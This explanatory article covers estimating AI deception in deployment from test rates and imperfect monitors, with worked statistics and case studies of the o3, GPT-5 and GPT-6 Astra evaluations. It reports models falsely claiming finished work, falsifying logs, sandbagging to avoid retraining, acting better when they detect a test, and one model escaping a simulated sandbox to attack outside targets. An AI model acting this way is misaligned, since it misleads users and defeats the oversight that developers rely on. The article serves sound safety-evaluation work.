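# From deception rates in AI tests to expected harm in deployment

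## How a rate in a test becomes a count in the world

A deception rate is the share of an AI model's responses, conversations or tasks in which the model misleads someone. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure such rates before releasing a model and publish some of them. Some companies also run a monitor, an automated system (usually another language model) that reads a model's output or reasoning and flags suspected misbehaviour, and they publish the share of actual misbehaviour it catches. These figures come from tests and samples, but a regulator or customer usually wants to know how many deceptive responses the model will give in use, how many of them a monitor will catch, how many false alarms it will raise, and how much damage the missed responses will do.

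Suppose a model deceives in 1 of every 100,000 replies. A tester who reads 10,000 replies has about a 90% chance of finding no deception. At 2.5 billion replies a day, roughly ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, the same model would deceive 25,000 times a day.

A model deceives when it misleads someone about a matter on which its own reasoning or record of actions points the other way, as when it tells a user that the software tests passed when it never ran them. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty because it learned the wrong year has made an ordinary error. Scheming is a narrower category, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend, for instance by failing a test on purpose to avoid retraining. A scheming model will usually have to deceive, but a model can also deceive without scheming, perhaps because reports of success earned it high marks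 in training. The number of deceptions therefore can't be inferred from the number of errors, and is itself a poor guide to the amount of scheming.

### How many replies there are

The last published message total for ChatGPT is more than a year old. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) quoted in National Review, reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the same traffic as over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second. A user's message normally gets one reply, so the number of messages is a fair estimate of the number of turns (replies by the model).

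The number of users has grown since. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as saying in early November 2026 that the service had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. If each of them still sends 26 messages a week, ChatGPT now handles about 4.4 billion messages a day. This extrapolation could be too high or too low. The average rises as accounts age, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, but the arrival of 200 million new users in two months lowers it.

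Google's assistant, Gemini, has a reported audience similar in size to ChatGPT's, but the two companies count users differently. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google counts people who use the app at least once a month. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) gives 950 million monthly users on July 22 and more than a billion by August 11. OpenAI's usage research counts only people who have sent a message in the past seven days. A billion monthly users and a billion weekly users can send very different numbers of messages, so ChatGPT's figure of 26 messages a week should not be applied to Gemini.

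Consumer chat is also only part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent (a model that uses tools to do software jobs by itself). OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. This gap matters because a model that does long jobs unsupervised has more to misreport than one that answers a simple question.

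### The unit of the rate

Rates per turn, per conversation, per task and per user are different numbers, even when they describe the same behaviour in the same model. Multiplying a rate by a volume gives a meaningful count only if both use the same unit.

Turns and conversations have an exact relation:

rate per conversation = rate per turn × average turns per conversation ÷ average deceptive turns per affected conversation

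If a model deceives in 1 turn out of 10,000 and its conversations average ten turns, 1 conversation in 1,000 is affected, assuming none contains more than one deceptive turn. But deceptive turns tend to cluster. For example, a model that falsely says it has read a file may defend that claim for the rest of the conversation. If each affected conversation contains five deceptive turns, only 1 conversation in 5,000 is affected at the same rate per turn.

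The gap can be much wider for tasks. A coding agent may take 200 actions and then write a single report on them. If the report is false, counting by task gives one deception in one attempt, while counting by action gives one in about 200. A reader can also overstate the number of deceptions by multiplying a per-task rate by a number of messages. Suppose a developer measures a deception rate of 1% per coding task, and a reader multiplies it by ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages to get 25 million deceptions a day. If only 1 message in 100 belongs to a coding task, and each task takes ten messages, there are 2.5 million such tasks a day and 25,000 deceptions. The reader's estimate is then 1,000 times too high, even though the rate and the message count are both correct.

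A rate per user also needs a time period. Someone who sends 26 messages a week receives about 1,340 replies in a year. If 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, that person has about a 12.5% chance of receiving at least one deceptive reply that year. The share of all users who receive one would be lower than 12.5%, because usage and deception are both uneven. People who give the model long, difficult jobs would receive several deceptive replies each, while many light users would receive none.

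Ordinary usage figures also depend on the choice of unit. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's search-like queries come to about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that the company counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* adds that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two. Anyone using "a fifth of Google" as the volume in a deception estimate would first have to find out what measure of Google's volume OpenAI used.

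### Expected count and the chance of at least one

Once the units match, the simplest quantity is the expected count. If N is the number of turns and p the probability that any one of them is deceptive, the expected number of deceptive turns is

N × p

The expected number of deceptive turns is the deception rate multiplied by the number of turns, whether or not the turns are independent. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion turns would include 10,000 deceptive ones on average.

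The chance of at least one event takes one more step. A single turn passes without deception with probability 1 − p. If the turns are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, the chance of at least one event is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends only on the expected count, Np. When the expected count is 0.01, the chance is about 1%, so the two are nearly equal. When the expected count is 1, the chance is 63%. At 3 it is 95%, and it barely rises after that, even though the expected count can grow without limit.

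Whether to use the expected count or the chance of at least one event depends on the harm. The expected count is right for harm that adds up. A false claim that some code works may waste an afternoon of its user's time, and a thousand such claims waste about a thousand afternoons. The chance of at least one such claim is useless here because it is nearly 100% at this scale. That chance matters when the first event would already be a disaster or would change what everyone does next, as it would if a model copied itself out of its developer's servers. If the probability of this were one in a billion per turn, a tester would almost certainly not see it in any ordinary evaluation. Yet with 2.5 billion turns a day, the chance of at least one occurrence on the first day would be about 92%.

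That last figure depends heavily on independence, which is doubtful for language models. Every copy of a released model has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so all copies share the same flaws. If a developer puts the average probability of some behaviour at 1 in 10 million per turn, the expected count over a billion turns is 100. If the turns are independent, at least one event is almost certain. But the average might instead reflect uncertainty about the model, with a 1% chance that training left a flaw that triggers the behaviour in 1 turn out of 100,000, and a 99% chance that the behaviour never occurs. The expected count is still 100, but the chance of at least one event is now 1%, and if the flaw exists there will be about 10,000 events. A developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know which of these situations it was in, and couldn't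 tell from the expected count.

### Why most flags can be false

The calculation so far has not included a monitor. With one, turns can be sorted by whether they are deceptive and whether the monitor flags them, which gives a two-by-two table. The table below covers a billion turns, about ten hours of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. It assumes that 1 turn in 100,000 is deceptive and that the monitor flags 90% of deceptive turns and 1% of innocent ones.

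| | Deceptive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,999,900 | 10,008,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 989,990,100 | 989,991,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Four rates describe the table. The base rate is the share of all turns that are deceptive, here 1 in 100,000. Recall is the share of deceptive turns that the monitor flags, 9,000 out of 10,000 or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-deceptive turns that it flags, 1%. Precision is the share of flagged turns that are deceptive, 9,000 out of 10,008,900 or about 0.09%. A reviewer would therefore read about 1,100 flagged turns for each deceptive one. At a minute per flag, reviewing all the flags from these ten hours would take about 21,000 people an eight-hour day.

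Many people, told that a monitor catches 90% of deception and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent turns, would guess that a flagged turn is probably deceptive. Recall and precision sound alike but run in opposite directions. Recall starts from the deceptive turns and asks how many of them the monitor flagged; precision starts from the flags and asks how many are deceptive. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects them. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Deceptive turns that the monitor flags make up a share b × r of all turns. Innocent turns that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. There are no other flags, so

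precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a turn is deceptive are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r ÷ f, which is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. That is a large factor, and the monitor is not a bad one, but deceptive turns are so rare that the odds after a flag are still only about 9 to 10,000.

The formula also shows that lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision far more than raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%, because it would add 1,000 true flags to 10 million false ones. For half of all flags to be true, true and false flags must be equal in number, so b × r = (1 − b) × f, and f must fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million innocent turns. The monitor in the table raises 10,000 per million. For nine flags in ten to be true, it could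 raise only one per million.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. It has an unpleasant consequence for published test results, since precision measured on one mix of cases does not carry over to another. Here is the same monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, on five different mixes:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
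| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, the monitor's precision will be almost 99%, but that figure applies only to that mix. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to deployment better, because each is measured on one kind of turn and does not depend on how common that kind is. Even they can shift if the deceptions in real traffic are subtler than those in the test, or if honest traffic includes unusual cases that the test left out.

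One obvious way for developers to address the problem is to send every flag to a second, more careful monitor. If that monitor also had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, 8,100 true cases and about 100,000 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 7.5%. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is generous, because an innocent turn that one language model wrongly flagged is probably confusing, and another model is more likely than usual to flag it too.

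The other way is to monitor only the turns where deception occurs. If all 10,000 deceptions occur in the 1% of turns where the model reports on work it has done, a developer can run the monitor on just those 10 million turns. The base rate there is 1 in 1,000. The monitor still catches 9,000 deceptions, but it raises about 100,000 false alarms instead of 10 million. This works only if the developer can easily identify the right turns and deception doesn't also occur in the turns left unmonitored.

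### From volume to harm

Narrowing the traffic in this way splits the base rate into two factors, and with them the whole calculation can go on one line:

expected harm = N × s × p × m × h

N is the number of turns, and s is the share of them in which the behaviour can occur. From here on, p is the rate within that share only. The chance that the monitor misses a deceptive turn is m, which equals one minus the monitor's recall. The last factor, h, is the average harm from one missed event, in whatever unit suits the case, such as money, hours or injuries. With a billion turns, a 1% share, a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance of being missed, 1,000 deceptions get through. If each wastes fifteen minutes of a person's time, the harm is 250 hours.

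Usage research can help estimate s. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that computer programming is a relatively small share. OpenAI's later data sort messages by whether the user is asking for information, wants the model to do something, or is expressing a view. False reports of finished work belong mostly to the messages that ask the model to do something, since there must be a task to report on. But categories like these were not designed to study deception, so they give at best a rough upper bound on s.

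Each factor has to be an average over only the cases that remain after the earlier factors are applied. This is easy to get wrong for h, the last factor. If a developer estimates h from all deceptive turns and gets fifteen minutes, but the monitor mostly misses subtle deceptions that each cause two hours of harm, then the true harm in the example is 2,000 hours, not 250. The chain also assumes that flagging a deception prevents its harm, but a monitor that reads a reply an hour after the user has acted on it may catch the deception without preventing any harm. False alarms also take up reviewers' time and delay honest work, which has to be counted separately.

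Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose a developer knows the volume well but knows each of the other four factors only to within a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, the final estimate is accurate to within a factor of about nine. If they all go in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81. Such an estimate can still distinguish a problem of a few hours a day from one of a few million, which is often enough to decide whether to act, but it is not precise enough to report to two decimal places.

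Developers focus mostly on the rate p, and how it can be used in the chain depends on how it was measured. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used the model to replay real past conversations. That sample already had the mix of ordinary traffic, so the result estimated s × p directly. A test designed to provoke deception puts the model only in situations where deception can occur. It gives a p for those situations, often a high one, but doesn't measure how often real users create similar situations.

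## Tests built to provoke deception: o3 and o4-mini

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in situations meant to tempt them into deception. The researchers counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. After a new kind of training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

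Most users never create situations like those in the tests, so multiplying 13% by ChatGPT's daily messages would not give the number of covert actions in real use.

### The scenarios and the training

The test suite had 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, each a simulated situation with its own instructions, files and tools. The researchers never told the models to act covertly, but put them in situations where covert behaviour would help to achieve a goal (Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Some goals came from the researchers' instructions, while the model had to infer others from the situation or had acquired them in training.

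*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes several of the scenarios. In one, the model receives an impossible software job, and the researchers check whether it submits work with a false claim of success. In another, the model records measurements that exceed a required limit, and can falsify the log to avoid penalties. In a third, the model takes a test of its own abilities and learns that a high score will have a bad consequence, such as the developers removing those abilities and not deploying it. The researchers look for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. This version gives the model no goal, so any sandbagging presumably reflects preferences from training.

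To reduce covert actions, the researchers used deliberative alignment. They wrote a short set of rules, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and trained the models to read and reason about the rules before acting. The training used only a narrow set of environments, in which the models had an incentive to break rules secretly. Different researchers built the 26 test evaluations independently, so a low rate of covert actions would mean that the training had carried over to unfamiliar situations. It mostly did, though a few serious failures remained, including runs in which a model reasoned about the rules and took a covert action anyway. After further ordinary training in skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

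### What the average estimates

The headline rates are averages over the suite:

test average = Σ (weight of each scenario × rate in that scenario)

Σ stands for the sum over all scenarios. The designers set the weights, even if only by choosing which scenarios to build. A team that writes five scenarios about sandbagging and one about false reports of finished work gives sandbagging five times the weight, regardless of how often each occurs in real use.

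An average can also hide a rise in one scenario behind a larger fall in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version of o3 from late in its training for general capability, before any safety training, with the version OpenAI released. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the log scenario but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the sandbagging scenario. The equally weighted average of the two fell from 48% to 6%, so a reader who saw only that average would conclude that the model had improved in both scenarios.

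Estimating a rate in deployment means keeping the measured rates and replacing the designers' weights with shares of real traffic:

deployment rate = Σ (traffic share of each context × rate in that context)

The table applies this to an invented model and three invented contexts.

| Context | Deception rate | Weight in test | Share of traffic | Contribution to deployment rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
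| Ordinary request | 0.1% | 1/3 | 99.9% | 0.0999% |
| Task that goes wrong | 2% | 1/3 | 0.09% | 0.0018% |
| Strong pressure to hide a failure | 20% | 1/3 | 0.01% | 0.0020% |
| Whole | 7.4% (test average) | 1 | 100% | 0.10% |

The test average is about 70 times the deployment rate, even though every measured rate is correct. Ordinary requests contribute 96% of the deployment rate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the context that designers of a provocative test have least reason to study. If the pressured context were ten times as common, the deployment rate would rise only to 0.12%. If the deception rate on ordinary requests were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the deployment rate would nearly halve. But if the true rate on an ordinary request is 0.1%, 100 runs would show no deception about 90% of the time.

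Few published tests include this step. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass–fail rates. They recommend multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by that kind's share of real queries, which gives one term of the sum above. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a deployment-weighted score beside the plain average. Ordinary usage statistics don't provide all of these shares, however, because they have no category for "strong pressure to hide a failure". A developer would need to sort a sample of real conversations into the same contexts as the tests, and this sorting would introduce errors.

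### Contexts that the test leaves out

Provocative tests can underestimate the rate of deception in deployment as well as overestimate it, because a context that nobody tested adds nothing to the estimate. If long coding jobs with broken tools made up 1% of the traffic in the table, reducing the share of ordinary requests to 98.9%, and the model deceived in 30% of the coding jobs, the true deployment rate would be 0.40%, four times the estimate. Similarly, a test with low stakes would miss deception by a model that deceives only when the stakes are high.

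The o3 study includes a hint of this problem. OpenAI also measured the effect of the anti-scheming training on Chat Deception, an internal set of conversations representative of production data, with realistic prompts that might lead a model to deceive. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to improve some code, and it says it has done so when it has not. Training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% on this set, compared with a roughly thirtyfold reduction on the main suite. OpenAI measured the two differently and warns against comparing them directly. Still, if a model deceived in 14.2% of such conversations and they made up 5% of its traffic (an assumed share), they alone would produce a deception rate of about 0.7% in deployment, which is higher than the 0.4% that o3 scored in scenarios built to provoke deception.

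Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states that a test with no failures limits the failure rate only on the kinds of prompt the test contained. It sets no limit on the rate in deployment unless the tester can justify a link between the two, because all the failures might occur on kinds of prompt that the test barely covered but real users send constantly. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks, which may look nothing like ordinary use.

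### Why more runs add little

Researchers usually run each scenario many times because a model's answers vary from run to run. Repeated runs give a more precise rate for that scenario but little information about others. Two thousand runs of one log-falsification prompt could estimate its rate to within a percentage point or two, but the rate in a slightly different factory or hospital would still be unknown.

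Kaur uses a standard correction for this, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. At ρ = 1 each scenario counts as a single observation, however often the researchers run it, as Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

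If a test has 26 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the correlation (ρ) between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 2,600 runs are worth about 85 independent ones. Increasing to 1,000 runs per scenario, or 26,000 in total, raises the effective sample size only to 86. The limit is the number of scenarios divided by ρ, here about 87, so only new scenarios would help much. An analyst who treats all 26,000 runs as independent will report an error margin about 17 times too narrow. One remedy is to estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs, which the software library *evalci* (2026) can do.

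Even this correction assumes that the 26 scenarios are a random sample of some larger population. Apollo and OpenAI chose scenarios they expected to be revealing, so the corrected margin covers other scenarios the same designers might have written, but not the difference between those scenarios and real traffic.

### How wording moves a rate

The deception rate in a scenario also depends on details that look minor. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* tested GPT-5, the successor to o3, in a version of the log scenario where regulators might shut down the model's organisation. GPT-5 falsified the log in 3.4% of runs when the instructions simply stated its goal ("Your goal is X"), and in 21% when they added that this was its only goal and nothing else mattered.

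The UK government's AI Security Institute found a larger effect in the opposite direction with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the experiment. The institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model broke out of the exercise and attacked outside targets, in some cases inventing identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

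So there is no single rate for "log falsification" to put into the reweighting formula, because each wording of the instruction is a separate context with its own share of traffic. If 2% of businesses that used GPT-5 for such work wrote the stronger instruction and the rest wrote the weaker one, the combined rate would be 3.8%.

The definition of deception matters as much as the prompt. Apollo adopted a stricter definition of a covert action in only one of its 24 GPT-5 environments, the impossible coding task, and the rate there dropped from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments had equal weight, this change lowered GPT-5's average by about 2.3 percentage points, to 2.46%. Under the old definition, the same behavior would have produced an average nearly twice as high.

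### Whether models behave better because they notice the test

In one scenario, the researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, and told it that it would not be released if the sandbagging was discovered. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had correctly worked out that it was being tested. A deception rate from such runs is weak evidence of what the model would do when it believed the situation was real.

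OpenAI and Apollo tested for this effect by editing o3's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed remarks about being in an evaluation, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is evidence that reasoning about being tested reduces covert actions.

The anti-scheming training also made these remarks more frequent, from 2.3% to 4.5% of o3's runs and from 0.9% to 5.5% of o4-mini's. They are still too rare to explain the whole improvement. Even if every trained o3 run with such a remark would otherwise have been covert, o3's covert rate would have been 4.9%, far below the original 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, against an original 8.7%, so the remarks could account for up to two thirds of its improvement.

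That limit applies only to awareness the model puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose weights are public. In each model, the internal activity at some layer distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs on a set of honesty tests showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs did. A model may therefore register that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it. The comparison doesn't show whether the model then acts differently.

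Results from other models are less consistent. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it recognised a test of its alignment, but later withdrew the claim that this was clear evidence that awareness improved its behaviour. GPT-5 showed this awareness in 14.4% of all runs but only 7.2% of deceptive ones. Differences between environments explained the gap, which could happen if the tests that were easier to recognise also provoked less deception. Apollo found no significant link between awareness and deception within most environments, and in one environment the runs with awareness were more often deceptive.

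Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested tend to find that its behavior changes. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers, and found that an opening note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models.

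But awareness does not always improve behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some models refuse a harmful request because they recognise a safety test, while others comply because they take the request to be hypothetical. The effect also seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that someone was testing its limits. No fixed correction for awareness can therefore convert a test rate into a deployment rate. Suppressing awareness during the test is more promising. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that this worked when researchers altered a model's internal activity, but they had trained that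 model to behave differently in tests.

By 2026 the problem had become serious enough for Apollo to discount its own results. It tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments over three days. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm AI welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs across the tests, or 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo judged that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment.

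This judgement follows because a clean result is informative only if a bad model would be unlikely to produce it. A hypothetical model deceives in 5% of runs when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises none of 100 tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognises half, the chance is about 8%, so a clean result is still some evidence against deception. If it recognises every test, it is certain to pass, and the result provides no evidence. Apollo could count the runs in which Astra mentioned a test, but not those in which it noticed one without saying so.

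Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted by the news site Transformer, has a different worry, which is that such steep falls between models may indicate "whack-a-mole", in which developers remove the specific behaviours being tested but leave the underlying motives in place. If so, the rates would be accurate for the tested scenarios but falsely reassuring about others.

### What such tests are good for

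Apollo calls the scenarios in the o3 study controlled stress tests in "non-typical environments", and does not present its averages as estimates of how often users encounter deception. OpenAI likewise warns that error rates on its difficult-prompt tests are not representative of average traffic. It wrote in the 2025 study that models in current use had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could do significant harm. The tests are meant to find out what a model may do under pressure before people give it work in which that pressure arises naturally.

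An unrealistic scenario can produce examples of a rare behaviour far more efficiently than a realistic one. If a behaviour occurs in 1 ordinary conversation in 100,000, researchers would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find one example. A scenario that provokes it 13% of the time yields about 13 examples in 100 runs, enough to study the model's reasoning and try out a remedy. Kaur's analysis supports this, provided the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. If 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would fail a trial, passing it once is as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 prompts on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 and a safer one once in 2,000. A single reproducible failure also proves that a model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean results can rule out.

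Such tests can also compare models, since every model faces the same scenarios. If one model has the lower rate in every scenario, it also has the lower average however the scenarios are weighted. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights. Across Apollo's 24 environments, GPT-5's average deception rate was 2.46%, about half o3's 5.12%. In the log scenario with the strongly worded goal, however, GPT-5 reported false values in 21% of runs and o3 in only 1%. A company that wanted a model to keep its safety records would have had reason to prefer o3, but could have learned this only from the rates for individual scenarios.

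## Estimating a true rate from an imperfect monitor: GPT-5

Apollo's scenarios could be used to compare GPT-5 with o3, but not to measure how often either model deceives ordinary users. OpenAI tried to measure that directly by running a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that reasons before it answers.

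Both figures are far below the rates in OpenAI's provocative tests of the same two models. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not get past, o3 deceived in 47% of responses and gpt-5-thinking in 17%. On questions about images that OpenAI had removed, the rates were 87% and 9%. The traffic figures are closer to what a user would meet, but they come from a monitor that makes mistakes, so they need correcting before being treated as deception rates.

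### What the monitor counted

The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI defines deception here as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. The total includes both minor and more worrying cases. In one category, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 because it more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases, though, it had no relevant source to cite.

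The 2.1% also covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. GPT-5 came with a router that sent easier questions to a faster model, gpt-5-main, which has no chain of thought for a monitor to read. Multiplying 2.1% by all of ChatGPT's messages would therefore include many replies that the study didn't cover. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.4 can't extend the series either, because they use different categories of misbehaviour.

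Both percentages are rates of raw flags, so they include false alarms and leave out missed deceptions. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%, using an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank AEI, presents the flag rates of 4.8% and 2.1% as the shares of responses with deceptive reasoning.

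### Correcting the flagged rate

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes the false alarms. Dividing by recall then adds back the deceptions that the monitor missed:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

In 100,000 responses from gpt-5-thinking, the monitor would flag 2,100. At 81% precision, 1,701 of those are deceptive and 399 are not. If the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses, there are 2,025 in total, and it missed 324. The corrected rate is about 2.0%, close to the raw 2.1%, because the 324 misses offset most of the 399 false alarms. The same calculation for o3 gives 4.6% instead of 4.8%.

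So AEI's reading causes little error here, but only because precision and recall happen to be similar. If precision were 40% and recall were unchanged, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 1.0%.

### Why precision does not carry over

The correction assumes that the monitor's precision on OpenAI's internal dataset also holds on production traffic. Precision depends on how common deception is, so this would be true only if deception were about equally common in both, or if a difference in how hard the cases are to classify happened to offset the difference in frequency.

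The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply 399 false alarms among 97,975 non-deceptive responses, a false-positive rate of about 0.41%. This rate is safer to apply in other settings than precision is. The table shows how a monitor with this false-positive rate and 84% recall would perform as deception becomes rarer. The last column shows what an analyst would estimate by still assuming 81% precision.

| True rate | Share flagged | Actual precision | Estimate assuming 81% precision |
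|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4.6% | 92% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 81% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.57% | 29% | 0.55% |
| 0.02% | 0.42% | 4% | 0.41% |

At a true rate of 0.2%, fewer than a third of the flags are correct and the estimate is nearly three times too high. At 0.02%, it is about twenty times too high. If a developer cut its model's deception rate a hundredfold, from 2% to 0.02%, an analyst who assumed a fixed precision would report only a fivefold improvement, because almost all the remaining flags would be false alarms.

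OpenAI's own comparison has a small version of this problem, because it uses one precision figure for two models with different deception rates. If precision were 81% on both models' traffic, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to be 0.96% on o3 and 0.41% on gpt-5-thinking. That is possible, since o3's non-deceptive responses might confuse the monitor more often, but the simpler explanation is that precision differed between the two models.

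### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

A better correction uses the false-positive rate in place of precision. Write F for the share of responses the monitor flags and, as before, b for the true rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. True and false flags add up to F:

F = b × r + (1 − b) × f = f + b × (r − f)

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by r − f gives

b = (F − f) ÷ (r − f)

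This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the flags that the monitor would raise if no responses were deceptive. The denominator is how much more likely the monitor is to flag a deceptive response than an innocent one, and dividing by it scales the remainder up to allow for misses. The formula requires a monitor that flags deceptive responses more often than innocent ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly.

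For gpt-5-thinking, the estimator gives (2.1% − 0.41%) ÷ (84% − 0.41%) = 2.0%. This necessarily matches the earlier answer, because the 0.41% came from the same figures. For o3, the same false-positive rate gives 5.3%, more than the 4.8% the monitor flagged.

That 0.41% is uncertain because it assumes that the monitor's precision was 81% on gpt-5-thinking's traffic. OpenAI measured that precision on the internal dataset and did not specify how many of the conversations there were deceptive. If half were, the monitor caught 42 of every 50 deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged about 10 of every 50 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 20% of production traffic, but it flagged 2.1%. So either most of the conversations in the dataset were innocent, or the innocent ones were much harder to judge than ordinary ones.

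The next table works out the true rates for several possible datasets, assuming that recall and the false-positive rate carry over to production.

| Deceptive share of dataset | Implied false-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.20% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 0.40% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | impossible | impossible |

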